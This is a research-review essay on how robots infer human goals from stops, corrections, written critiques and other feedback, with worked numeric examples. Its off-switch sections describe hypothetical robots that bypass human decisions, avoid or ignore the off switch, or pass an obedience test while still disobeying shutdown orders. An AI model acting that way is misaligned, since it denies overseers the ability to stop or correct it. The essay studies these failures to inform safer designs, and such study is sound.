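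*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) reports a similar pattern for people correcting a robot arm. A model that used several features of the arm's motion predicted the timing of corrections better than a Boltzmann model did. Many corrections came near the end of the movement, when their timing added little because the place where people grabbed the arm already revealed the goal.

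### Two models of a stop

A stop contains less information than a correction because it doesn't show what the robot should have done instead. For a planned run of T steps, the Boltzmann model that Ghosal and colleagues use is

P(stop after t steps) = exp(β · G(first t steps)) / Σ exp(β · G(first k steps)),

where G is the return and the sum runs over every k from 0 to T. Baur and colleagues use a hazard, which is the probability that the supervisor steps in at step τ if they have not done so already:

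h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ · Σ ρ^(τ−t) · Δ(t)).

The sum runs over all steps t up to τ. Δ(t) is how far the robot's action fell short of the best one available, ρ reduces the weight of older mistakes, and λ sets how unforgiving the supervisor is.

Suppose the cup-carrying robot plans to take eight steps along the rug, although it could step off at any moment without penalty. Two owners each assign a penalty of 1 to every rug step. One is nervous and always stops the robot after two steps, while the other is patient and always stops it after six. The table shows what each learner would infer, assuming β = 1 for the Boltzmann choice, and λ = 0.25 and ρ = 1 for the hazard.

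| Owner | Inferred from a Boltzmann choice | Inferred from a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous, stops after 2 steps | Each rug step costs 0.35 | Each rug step costs 2.2 |
| Patient, stops after 6 steps | Each rug step is worth 0.35 | Each rug step costs 0.22 |

The Boltzmann learner infers that the patient owner likes the rug, because it assumes that someone who disliked it would have stopped the robot sooner. No other positive β would change this conclusion, because β measures reliability, not patience. Fitting β also hardly helped when short-sighted people stopped the robot.

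The hazard learner correctly infers that both owners dislike the rug, but it exaggerates the nervous owner's dislike and understates the patient owner's. Since λ and the size of the mistakes appear only as a product, a wrong λ rescales the inferred size of the mistakes, just as a wrong β rescales rewards. The rescaling does no harm if the robot learns only from stops, but it distorts trade-offs between those mistakes and rewards of known size.

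The hazard model can't account for false alarms, because its hazard is zero while the robot makes no mistakes. Suppose a third owner likes the rug but stops the robot after two steps because of a noise in the street. The hazard learner will infer a penalty of 2.2 per rug step, compared with 0.35 for the Boltzmann learner. A designer could allow for false alarms by adding a small constant to the hazard.

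Both models also treat the absence of a stop as evidence. With the numbers above, the hazard model predicts that an owner who dislikes the rug will let the robot take all eight steps only about once in 8,000 crossings. A robot that crosses without being stopped will therefore become almost certain that the rug is harmless, even if the owner was in another room.

The takeovers that Teegavarapu and colleagues observed fit an accumulating hazard better than a reaction to one bad action. If there is no reward until the end of the task, no discounting and no chance events, the fall in value over a stretch of the task equals the total size of the mistakes in it. But this evidence comes from takeovers, and people may press a stop button for other reasons, such as fear of injury.

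### A stop is also a command

A robot that switches off whenever someone presses the button doesn't need β, λ or a list of features to do so. If the patient owner stops it after six steps, it doesn't take the last two, even if it wrongly concludes that the owner likes the rug, or if the owner stopped it because the cup was tilted and it knows nothing about tilting. Comparisons and ratings can't offer this protection because people give them after the run is over.

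However, the benefit is limited to that run. A robot that also learns from the stop may cross the rug more often the next day. If it learns nothing, it will probably repeat the mistake, and the owner will have to be there to stop it.

Obedience also protects people only if the command comes in time and stopping is safe. A car that stops in the fast lane may cause the accident its passenger feared. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines good shutdown behaviour relative to particular circumstances. It also replaces the usual button with any request to shut down. This brings back some of the problem of interpretation, because a robot has to recognise a request before it can obey.

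### Why would a robot leave its off switch alone?

A robot that can plan may find a way to avoid being stopped. If it expects reward for finishing its task, being switched off means losing that reward. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot would choose to keep its off switch working even if no rule forced it to.

In their game, a robot has a plan worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person.

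If the person is perfectly rational, they allow the plan only when U is not negative. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacks. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

If the person can make mistakes, the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against the person's chance of error. Suppose it believes that a plan's value U is either 2 or −3, and that the person allows the plan with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β · U)).

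| Robot's belief that the plan is worth 2 | Assumed β | Expected value of acting at once | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Infinite | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 70% | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 99% | Infinite | 1.95 | 1.98 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.95 | 1.74 |

The robot bypasses the person in the third and fifth rows, either because it thinks their judgement is too poor or because it is too sure of its own. When the robot's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

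σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows the plan, and its slope π′ is how strongly the person's decision responds to the plan's value, U. A correction is a decision against what the robot would have done by itself. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the person's decisions did not depend on U.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think robots should sometimes act without waiting for a person's decision. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. They also show that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies is less useful, because it cannot tell which plans are worth proposing.

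The earlier advice to underestimate β can backfire when the robot decides whether to defer. In the first three rows of the table, suppose the person is perfectly rational but the robot assumes β = 0.1. The robot acts at once, for an expected value of 0.50 instead of the 1.40 it would get by waiting. The opposite mistake loses much less: if the person's β is 0.1 and the robot assumes perfect rationality, it waits and gets 0.39 instead of 0.50. Assuming a low β keeps the robot from drawing strong conclusions from a stop, but for the same reason it makes the robot less willing to let the person decide.

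The game also lasts only one round. A robot with many tasks ahead would lose the value of all of them by switching off, so it might ignore a stop prompted by one bad plan. The person would need a way to reject the plan without switching the robot off.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that Nature draws the plan's value from a probability distribution. In the original game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot's belief matches this distribution. They leave the effects of a wrong model to future work.

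### Obedience under a wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question to a series of orders. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers the person's reward function from the orders and then takes the action it considers best. If the second robot's model is correct and the person sometimes makes mistakes, the second robot does at least as well on average as the first, and it can do better only by disobeying some orders.

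A wrong β, the parameter for how rational the person is assumed to be, didn't affect a robot that acted on the reward function that best fitted the orders, because the error only rescaled the robot's estimates. It could change the actions of a robot that combined the orders with a prior belief. This agrees with what Skalse and Abate later proved about demonstrations.

In simulations with ten actions and ten features, a robot whose model lacked some of the features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than one with the correct model, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

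Their analysis also shows how a robot can be unable to obey a stop. A robot that acts only on inferred rewards never follows an order unless some reward function it considers would make that action best. Suppose it can move left, stand still or move right, and its reward depends on a single feature whose values for these actions are −1, 0 and 1. A positive weight on the feature makes moving right best, and a negative weight makes moving left best. Standing still is never better than both, so the robot will not learn to prefer it, however many times it is told to stop.

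Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often it would have chosen the ordered action after seeing only that order. A robot with a good model should nearly always agree with the order. If the robot often disagrees, its model probably lacks an important feature, so it keeps obeying. In their simulations, the test helped robots whose models lacked features and did not hurt the others.

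### How a faulty robot defeats the off switch

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that a robot's uncertainty gives little protection if its model contains a mistake the robot hasn't detected. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a reward function that only the person knows.

In Carey's main example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which of the two the risky action is worth and can give the robot orders. In one robot out of ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot believes the bad outcome is worth 54. That robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

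The bad outcome therefore occurs in 5% of all cases and lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding an off switch makes no difference, because the faulty robot is sure it should continue. It can learn from a stop which of its known possibilities is true, but it considers all of them good.

If designers force the robot to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it does something else. This yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. The switch works even if the robot's models of the reward and the person are both wrong.

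It stops working if the robot can reach its goal by a route where nobody can press the switch. A faulty robot will take that route. Carey considers two ways to remove the temptation:

- A large reward for switching off makes even a working robot switch itself off, so it achieves nothing.
- A reward for switching off that equals what the robot expects from continuing makes it indifferent once it reaches the switch. But it will still avoid the switch if it gains even a little by doing so, for instance by using the switch's parts for something else.

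Carey also describes an error that the test by Milli and colleagues would miss. Suppose a robot cannot tell shutting down apart from another action. Whenever the person orders a shutdown, the robot records only an order for "the action", which it predicts perfectly. It passes the test but then does the other action every time it is told to shut down.

One reply is that Carey's robots are too certain. A robot that considered the correct reward function possible could learn from repeated stops. This is also the reason to give it extra features. Carey answers that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that nobody can reason exactly over so many possibilities.

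Another reply is that a forced shutdown also depends on code that may contain errors. Carey accepts that some part of the system has to work, but would rather rely on a small module that engineers can check than on the whole reward function, prior belief and list of actions. *Human Control* (2023) shows how much a robot without such a module may need to get right. It proves that a CIRL robot will shut down appropriately if four conditions hold. One is that the person never asks for a shutdown when it isn't needed, which is not true of the nervous owner. Another is that the robot knows what the person has observed, which fails when the owner has seen something behind the robot.

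Some researchers avoid having the robot infer why a person stopped it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes learning methods that do not teach the robot to prevent interruptions. Some change the reward so that the robot is indifferent to an interruption, while others have it plan as if interruptions will never happen. But the robot then learns nothing from a stop about what the person wants.

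A designer could use a stop as both a command and evidence by having a separate module carry it out while the learner treats it as weak evidence. Carey's objection still applies to the learner, which may conclude that it should stay away from the switch. The module therefore has to override the robot's actions. Even when the robot's reward function is wrong, the robot must have no incentive to damage or ignore the module and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within the CIRL framework but does not construct one.

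## Do written critiques survive a wrong model of the writer?

A written critique can state the person's reasons, which the robot would have to guess from a push or a press of the stop button. If the owner writes "I only crossed the rug because I was late", the robot doesn't have to conclude that the rug is unimportant. It still has to make assumptions about how people write, such as whether they mention everything that bothers them and whether they mean their praise.

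### Two ways to turn words into a goal

One approach models the speaker explicitly, using a theory of language understanding called the Rational Speech Acts framework. It treats a message as a Boltzmann-rational choice among the things the person could have said. The formula replaces the return with U, the message's usefulness to the listener if a given reward function were the true one. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function, as with other feedback. Suppose the owner writes "Keep off the fringe of the rug". "Keep off the rug" would have been shorter, so the learner infers that the rest of the rug is fine. This is wrong if the owner mentioned the fringe only because the robot had just tripped over it. But the designer can find the source of the error, because the model has explicit assumptions about the alternative messages, their meanings, the writer's aim and β.

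The other approach gives the critique to a language model, which turns it into a label, a revised answer or a reward. The human model is then whatever the language model learned about writers during training, which may include that "interesting" can be faint praise. A designer can test the language model on examples or change its instructions, but it has no β to lower and no list of alternative messages to inspect.

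### Learning from unrestricted chat

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a ten-round game. In each round, one player steered a robot for eight seconds to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The other, who could see the values, then wrote whatever feedback they liked. Praise or criticism of the whole run appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions of the shapes in 34%, and advice on what the player should have done in only 6%.

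The researchers then built three learners. The literal learner scores the sentiment of each message and identifies the features the message refers to. "Good job" refers to everything the robot just collected, while a description refers only to the features it names. The learner then uses linear regression to find the feature values that best explain the scores.

The pragmatic learner adds two assumptions about writers. It treats a message without a clear sentiment, such as "pink circles", as praise, and it lowers the value of any feature the writer doesn't mention. The third learner is a neural network trained on the earlier conversations.

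In a live test with 148 new teachers, the literal learner earned 34.7% of the maximum score, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, although they could also see their scores.

The two assumptions therefore added about 8 percentage points, but they could easily mislead a learner elsewhere. If an owner shouts "The rug!", the pragmatic learner detects no sentiment and treats the shout as praise. With the experiment's settings, it would value the rug at about 15, while the best shape in the game was worth 10.

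The network had learned its own assumptions. It misread negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data. It also improved most when its messages came from many teachers instead of one, which suggests it was vulnerable to individual writing styles.

### Misjudging how far ahead the writer is thinking

A comment may apply only to the present situation or to every future one. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, study this difference with a simulated guide who advises a mushroom picker. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value, blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds. The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "green is worth 2". The guide's horizon, H, is the number of patches they have in mind, and the usefulness of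 a message is

U = (1/H) · reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) · average reward in future patches.

Suppose the patch contains a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a striped red one worth −1 and a solid blue one worth −2. At H = 1, the best instruction is to take the spotted red one. At H = 10, naming spotted green, which is worth 3, would be more useful even though this patch has none: its U is 0.61, compared with 0.33 for spotted red. A listener that assumes H = 10 and hears "take the spotted red one" will therefore overrate spotted red mushrooms everywhere, when the guide meant only that the spotted red one was the best of these three.

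In the simulations, a listener that assumed too long a horizon did worse than one that took the guide literally. A listener that inferred the horizon together with the rewards avoided this problem. It could infer the horizon because guides tend to give instructions when their horizon is short and descriptions when it is long.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, repeated the test with 99 people, who chose 2,772 messages from menus. The researchers told participants whether the picker would visit one, two or four patches. In the table, picking at random would earn 0 on average, and picking with perfect knowledge would earn 1.75. The last column shows results for listeners that also learned from the mushrooms they picked.

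| How the listener interprets the message | Average reward in future patches | Total performance loss over 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Without any message, the loss was 12.14. Even the listeners with a fixed horizon did better than the literal listener, so assuming a fixed horizon seems to do less harm here than in the simulations. But these averages combine all three horizons, so they may hide harm to the people who were thinking of only one patch.

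A wrong β also hurt the listener that inferred H. It earned 0.94 at the best value, β = 3, compared with 0.85 at β = 1 and 0.91 at β = 10. Assuming too low a β therefore did more harm than assuming too high a β, the opposite of what Ghosal and colleagues found with demonstrations. One likely reason is that people rarely chose a bad message. Each listener also learned from only one message, so mistakes could not accumulate.

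The speaker model also contained an unplanned error. It predicted that people would exaggerate to steer the picker more strongly, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 instead of 1, but people almost always told the truth. The listener that inferred H earned 0.07 less from descriptions than a literal listener did, because it treated true statements as possible exaggerations. It earned 0.42 more than the literal listener from instructions.

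These results directly measure the loss from a wrong speaker model, which is modest. But the listener knew every possible message and exactly what each one meant, which is never true of free text.

### Telling compared with showing

Writers can also be wrong about the learner. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) tested this with 164 pairs in a similar collecting game. All the teachers could see what each object was worth, but only some could see the colours and shapes that the learner saw. They taught either by chat or by replaying the level while the learner watched.

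| Teaching method | Learner's score when the teacher saw colours and shapes | Learner's score when the teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

Players without a teacher also scored 59, so chat didn't help when the teacher couldn't see the colours and shapes. These teachers fell back on comments such as "first one was -7", which gave learners little information about new objects. Most demonstrators played as well as they could, which didn't require knowing what the learner saw.

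Likewise, "The cup is tilted" is of little use to a robot that knows only the cup's height.

Language has an advantage over demonstration when teacher and learner can refer to the same features. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) had 208 pairs teach rules of varying complexity. Language conveyed the rules more accurately than demonstration, especially the complex ones. People who watched demonstrations tended to infer simpler rules than the true ones. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, hiding the features from teachers harmed teaching through language but not through demonstration.

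These comparisons favour demonstrations in one respect, because they leave out the short-sightedness and clumsiness that make demonstrations misleading. The teachers could see the value of every object, and 75% of the demonstrations in the second experiment earned the highest possible score. In simulations with artificial agents, *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found that language was more robust to incompetent teachers, although demonstrations worked better on easy tasks. Language seems safer when the teacher performs the task badly, and demonstration seems safer when the teacher doesn't know what the learner perceives.

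### Training on critiques with a hidden interpreter

Some recent language-model training uses human critiques to improve generative reward models, which critique two answers before choosing the better one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even in leading models, 20% to 30% of correct choices come with flawed critiques. Wang and colleagues therefore also reward a model for writing critiques similar to those people wrote about the same answers.

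Another language model, acting as the interpreter, extracts the main points from both critiques and measures their overlap with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's points that the person also made) and recall (the share of the person's points that the model made). The model earns extra reward if it chooses the right answer and F1 is above 0.5. This raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match the average of the seven scores it lists.

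The result depends on which language model interprets the critiques. On 49 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, this method judged critiques correctly 73% of the time with the least accurate model and 92% with the most accurate.

The scoring rule also assumes that people mention everything important. Suppose an answer has three serious flaws and the person mentions only one. A critique that lists all three has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so

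F1 = 2 · (1/3 · 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5,

and it earns no extra reward. A critique that makes only the person's point scores 1 and does earn it. The person's omission therefore teaches the model to leave things out too.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use a rule that avoids this particular problem. A language model turns the human critique into a checklist, and the score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e),

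where m is the number of points matched, u the number missed and e the number misstated. Extra points cost nothing, so the critique that lists all three flaws scores 1. This rule assumes that what people mention is important, but not that everything else is unimportant. Li and colleagues had human critiques for only 12,000 of their 60,000 examples, and they trained the checklist writer to handle the rest. Their method did better than that of Wang and colleagues, but the two differ in several ways, so the scoring rule may not be the reason.

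*Masked IRL* (2025) also uses a hidden interpreter, a language model that clarifies ambiguous instructions for a robot and marks which parts of a situation matter. The robot combines this output with demonstrations. If the language model wrongly marks a rug as irrelevant, the robot may ignore what the demonstrations show about it.

### What happens when the critiques get worse

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to varying the quality of critiques, although a language model wrote them. The model reviewed other models' actions in customer-service and shopping tasks, marked the mistakes, explained them and supplied corrections. Models trained to reproduce the explanations had success rates that averaged 5.0 percentage points higher than those of models trained to reproduce the corrections. Without the result for one model on one task, the average difference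 is 3.1 points.

The critic normally had access to the correct actions and the grading criteria. The table shows success rates on the customer-service tasks for three models trained on both explanations and corrections.

| Model | Before training | Informed critic | Uninformed critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 46.6% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 52.1% | 44.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 60.3% | 57.7% |

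Training treats the critic as correct in both cases, and the uninformed critic fits that assumption less well. All three models still improved with the uninformed critic, reaching 73% to 96% of the success rate they reached with the informed one. But the missing information could have affected the marking and corrections as well as the explanations, so the loss can't be attributed to the explanations alone.

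Other studies vary how much the critic writes. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) reports that full text feedback generally works better than a bare verdict of right or wrong. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) examines bare verdicts, verdicts with the correct answer, and step-by-step evaluations.

None of these studies measures how much worse the learned goal gets when the learner has the wrong model of a person who writes free-text critiques. None of them has people write with a known bias or gives the interpreter a false description of the writer, so there is no retention ratio to compare with those for other kinds of feedback. One test would be to give blunt and polite people the same reward function, collect their critiques, and check whether the interpreter infers the same goal from both groups. A survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026),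 calls the quality of verbal feedback the key factor in performance and lists the lack of formal guarantees as one of the field's open challenges.

### How much is a stated reason worth?

The best argument for critiques is that they can separate a mistake from a preference. An owner who crosses the rug may be in a hurry or may not care about the rug. Behaviour alone can't show which, but an accurate one-sentence critique can.

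Suppose the robot considers both explanations equally likely, and 90% of hurried owners who care about the rug would say "I was in a hurry". The robot's belief after hearing this should depend on what share of owners who don't care about the rug would say the same.

| Indifferent owners who would give the excuse | Belief that the owner minds the rug | Belief after a second excuse, if treated as independent |
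|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 30% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

If the true figure is 90% but the robot assumes 5%, it becomes almost certain without evidence. People who rationalise their actions may sincerely believe their explanations, so asking them again won't correct the error.

Omission and politeness cause similar trouble. In the experiment by Sumers and colleagues, many chat teachers who could see the colours and shapes named the best objects at once but waited until later, if they did it at all, to say that triangles were worthless. Their most common two-word phrase was "good job". A learner that applies such praise to the whole run will also credit the step on the rug that a polite owner chose not to mention. Vague criticism is no easier to use, since "be more careful" could refer to the rug, the cup or the cat.

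With a critique, the learner therefore has to guess why someone wrote what they did instead of why they acted as they did. This is better when the learner can check the stated reason. For example, if an owner says they cross the rug only when they're late, the learner can check whether they walk around it on a free Sunday.

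## What do experiments with several kinds of feedback side by side show?

In a simulation, Baur and colleagues gave a learner the wrong human model for comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops in the same task and compared the damage. This is probably the most direct test so far of which kind of feedback degrades most gracefully, but it leaves out corrections and written critiques, and no humans took part.

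### One reward function and four human models

Their learner, MAVRL, looks for a single reward function that explains all the feedback. A neural network gives each situation a mean reward and a variance, which expresses how uncertain the learner is. The learner samples rewards from this distribution and calculates how probable each piece of feedback would be under them, using a separate formula for each kind. A second network estimates the action values that the formulas for demonstrations and stops require. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

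Σ log P(feedback of each kind | rewards) − λ₁ · D(learned rewards ‖ prior) + λ₂ · consistency,

where the sum runs over the four kinds. The divergence D keeps the rewards close to a prior guess unless the feedback justifies moving them. The consistency term is highest when the rewards from one network match the action values from the other.

With earlier methods, a designer often had to decide how much a demonstration should count relative to a comparison. In MAVRL, the probabilities determine this weighting, so the weighting depends on how reliable the designer assumes each kind of feedback to be.

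The experiments tested the learner on three small grids, named cliff, sparse and trap. It received 1 demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 short runs that a supervisor could stop. The experiments then changed how the simulated person behaved but gave the learner no information about the change.

| Kind of feedback | What the learner assumes | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | β = 5 | β = 0.01 |
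| Demonstrations | β = 10 | β = 0.1 |
| Ratings | No extra noise in the impression of quality | Extra noise with a standard deviation of 2 |
| Stops | Stop propensity of 2 | Stop propensity of 0.1 |

The stop propensity sets how readily the supervisor steps in. At the worst moment of a typical run, the learner predicts an 86% chance of a stop, but the real chance is under 10%.

The next table shows the average score of a learner given only one kind of feedback, before and after the change, with the retention ratio in brackets. A random policy scores 0, and a policy trained on the true reward function scores about 100.

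| Kind of feedback | Cliff | Sparse | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59.2 → 46.9 (0.79) | 80.0 → 20.0 (0.25) | 78.3 → 43.0 (0.55) |
| Demonstrations | 80.4 → 15.0 (0.19) | 95.0 → 9.9 (0.10) | 46.5 → 43.0 (0.93) |
| Ratings | 41.1 → 29.6 (0.72) | 58.8 → 30.0 (0.51) | 60.4 → 35.5 (0.59) |
| Stops | 84.1 → 29.0 (0.35) | 90.0 → 20.0 (0.22) | 46.1 → 46.1 (1.00) |

Demonstrations lost the most on the cliff and sparse grids, while ratings and comparisons lost the least. The order was reversed on the trap grid, where stops and demonstrations lost almost nothing.

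### Kinds that started high fell furthest

Differences in how well each kind of feedback scored with a correct human model explain the reversal. On the sparse and trap grids, kinds with higher scores always had lower retention ratios. On the cliff grid, the two kinds with the lowest scores also had higher retention ratios than the two with the highest scores.

We would expect this if the changes destroyed nearly all the information in the feedback. Every learner would then fall to a similar low score, and the ratio would mainly reflect how well it had scored with a correct model. On the trap grid, the learner with misread stops scored 46.1 in all ten runs, exactly its average with a correct model. A robot that avoids the traps but never reaches the goal might well score about that much. If so, the ratio is 1.00 because the robot learned little from the stops even with a correct model.

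The number of runs is also small. On the sparse grid, the averages and their margins of error are consistent with each run either succeeding completely or failing. If so, the learner with the wrong model would have succeeded in two of ten runs with comparisons, one with demonstrations, three with ratings and two with stops. If two kinds of feedback were equally good, a gap as large as one success against three would still appear more than half the time. On the cliff grid, the standard errors of the scores after the change are between 10.7 and 14.5 points.

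Averaged over the three grids, the retention ratio is 0.61 for ratings, 0.53 for comparisons, 0.52 for stops and 0.41 for demonstrations. The average score after the change is 36.6 for comparisons, 31.7 for both ratings and stops, and 22.6 for demonstrations. Demonstrations come last on both measures, but ratings have the highest retention ratio and comparisons have the highest score.

### The errors were not equally large

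The people who gave comparisons and demonstrations chose almost at random. If one clip earned 1 more per step than the other, a person with β = 0.01 would prefer it 50.2% of the time, while the learner would predict 99.3%. If one of the five possible actions was better than the rest by 1, a demonstrator with β = 0.1 would take it 21.6% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, while the learner would predict that action almost every time.

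The change to the ratings was much milder than the changes to the comparisons and demonstrations. The simulated raters' impressions already contain noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8, which the learner's formula allows for. The extra noise raises the standard deviation to about 2.7, which has roughly the same effect as dividing β by 1.5. Baur and colleagues divided β by 500 for comparisons and by 100 for demonstrations. The high average ratio for ratings is therefore weak evidence that ratings are robust.

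For stops, the supervisor became more lenient instead of noisier. The prior discourages the learner from compensating by rescaling the rewards, and a lenient supervisor also provides fewer stops to learn from.

The amount of feedback also matters. In a separate test with only 64 runs to supervise, stops that fitted the learner's model scored 16.9 on the cliff grid and 15.0 on the sparse grid, less than the 29.0 and 20.0 that the learner got from 256 runs with the wrong model. With only 64 runs, a wrong model could hardly have lowered the scores from stops. Having only a single demonstration instead makes errors more damaging, because a random demonstration has no others to offset it, whereas random answers to 64 comparisons partly cancel out.

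None of the simulated people was short-sighted, held false beliefs or overlooked an option. The experiment therefore mostly extends what Ghosal and colleagues found about overestimating β, and it doesn't show which kind of feedback degrades most under a systematic bias.

### What combining the four kinds protects against

The learner scored 100 on the cliff and sparse grids and 95.3 on the trap grid when it had all four kinds of feedback and a correct human model. Baur and colleagues made the model wrong for one kind of feedback at a time, and finally for all four at once. The table shows the retention ratios.

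| Kind with the wrong human model | Cliff | Sparse | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Demonstrations | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Ratings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Stops | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| All four | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Bad comparisons, ratings or stops hardly lowered the learner's score. The ratios of 1.05 are just the score of 100 after the change divided by the 95.3 before it, so they don't mean that errors helped.

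Part of this protection comes from redundancy. A learner given a demonstration and stops, but no comparisons or ratings, scored 99.2 on the cliff grid and 100 on the sparse grid. The combined learner also had 385 pieces of feedback, while the learner with only comparisons had 64. When the researchers limited every learner to 64 pieces in total, the combination scored 61.9, 52.9 and 46.3 on the three grids, and comparisons alone scored 59.0, 70.0 and 74.5. In three simulated control tasks with equal amounts of feedback, the combination did about as well as the best single kind. Baur and colleagues did not report how a combined learner with such limited feedback performs when the human model is wrong.

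The bad demonstration did far more harm. On the cliff and sparse grids, a learner given any one of the other three kinds of feedback, correctly modelled, scored higher than a learner given all three plus the bad demonstration. A designer who suspected the demonstrator was unreliable would have done better to discard the demonstration.

Baur and colleagues conclude that the demonstration sets the limit on how badly the combined learner can do, and that errors do not add up across kinds of feedback. This fits the results on the cliff and sparse grids, where making the other three models wrong too caused no further loss. On the trap grid, however, doing so lowered the score from 73.0 to 53.8, so the other kinds of feedback had still been helping there.

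### Why one demonstration could outweigh everything else

Suppose one action is better than each of the four alternatives by 1 under the true reward function. At the assumed β of 10, the learner gives each wrong action a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Now suppose a person compares two ten-step clips, one of which contains an extra reward of 1. The simulation uses the average reward per step, so the clips differ by only 0.1, and at the assumed β of 5 the learner gives the wrong answer a probability of 38%.

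Under the learner's model, a wrong comparison is therefore unsurprising, but a wrong step in a demonstration is nearly impossible unless the reward function is different. The near-random demonstrator takes a wrong step almost four times in five, and to explain these steps the learner has to reject the true reward function, even if hundreds of other pieces of feedback mildly support it.

Baur and colleagues present the absence of hand-set weights as an advantage of their method, and it is one when the human model is correct. When they trained a separate reward function on each kind of feedback and averaged the results, the score on the cliff grid was 54.9 instead of 100. But the β assumed for each kind of feedback also acts as a weight, and a β that is a hundred times too high gives the demonstration far too much influence. They mention that the learner could infer these noise levels along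 with the rewards, but it kept them fixed in this test, so the experiment doesn't show how much that would help.

### Six kinds of feedback with added noise

Metz and colleagues reached a different conclusion about demonstrations. They simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and descriptive preferences, mostly for simulated bodies that learn to run, walk or swim. A description gives the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions, and a descriptive preference says which of two such groups is better. The researchers trained a separate reward function on 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback, then repeated this with increasing noise.

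As the noise grew, the learned rewards became less correlated with the true ones. The correlation dropped more for ratings and comparisons and was most stable for descriptions. For demonstrations, it was low from the start and changed less.

The result for descriptions is unsurprising, because a description gives the learner almost exactly what it has to learn, the reward in a particular kind of situation. Few people could provide 10,000 descriptions, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that they would be hard to collect from people.

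The apparent robustness of demonstrations has more to do with how the noise works. The researchers slightly altered the numbers that describe the situations and actions in an expert's recorded run, rather than simulating a demonstrator who makes bad decisions. The learner assumed the altered run was better than one by a robot that acts at random, which is usually still true of an expert's run with some distortion. In the experiment by Baur and colleagues, the demonstrator was close to random, so the learner's main assumption about demonstrations was false.

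The noise in the comparisons also differed. Metz and colleagues added noise to the returns of both clips and reversed the preference if the noise changed which clip had the higher return. These reversals happen mostly when the clips are about equally good, and the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for such mistakes. Metz and colleagues note that their method may underestimate real errors such as misclicks, which can reverse an easy comparison as readily as a hard one.

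A lower correlation did not reliably lead to worse behaviour. Robots trained on noisy feedback often performed surprisingly well, and moderate noise sometimes improved their performance, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise may stop the learner from giving too much weight to tiny differences between runs. Descriptions were again the most robust by this measure, although noise affected them strongly in the swimming task. Each noise level had only three runs.

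In both experiments, noise can damage ratings and comparisons, and no kind of feedback was best in every task. In both, a kind of feedback that performs poorly even without noise can look robust because its performance can't drop much further.

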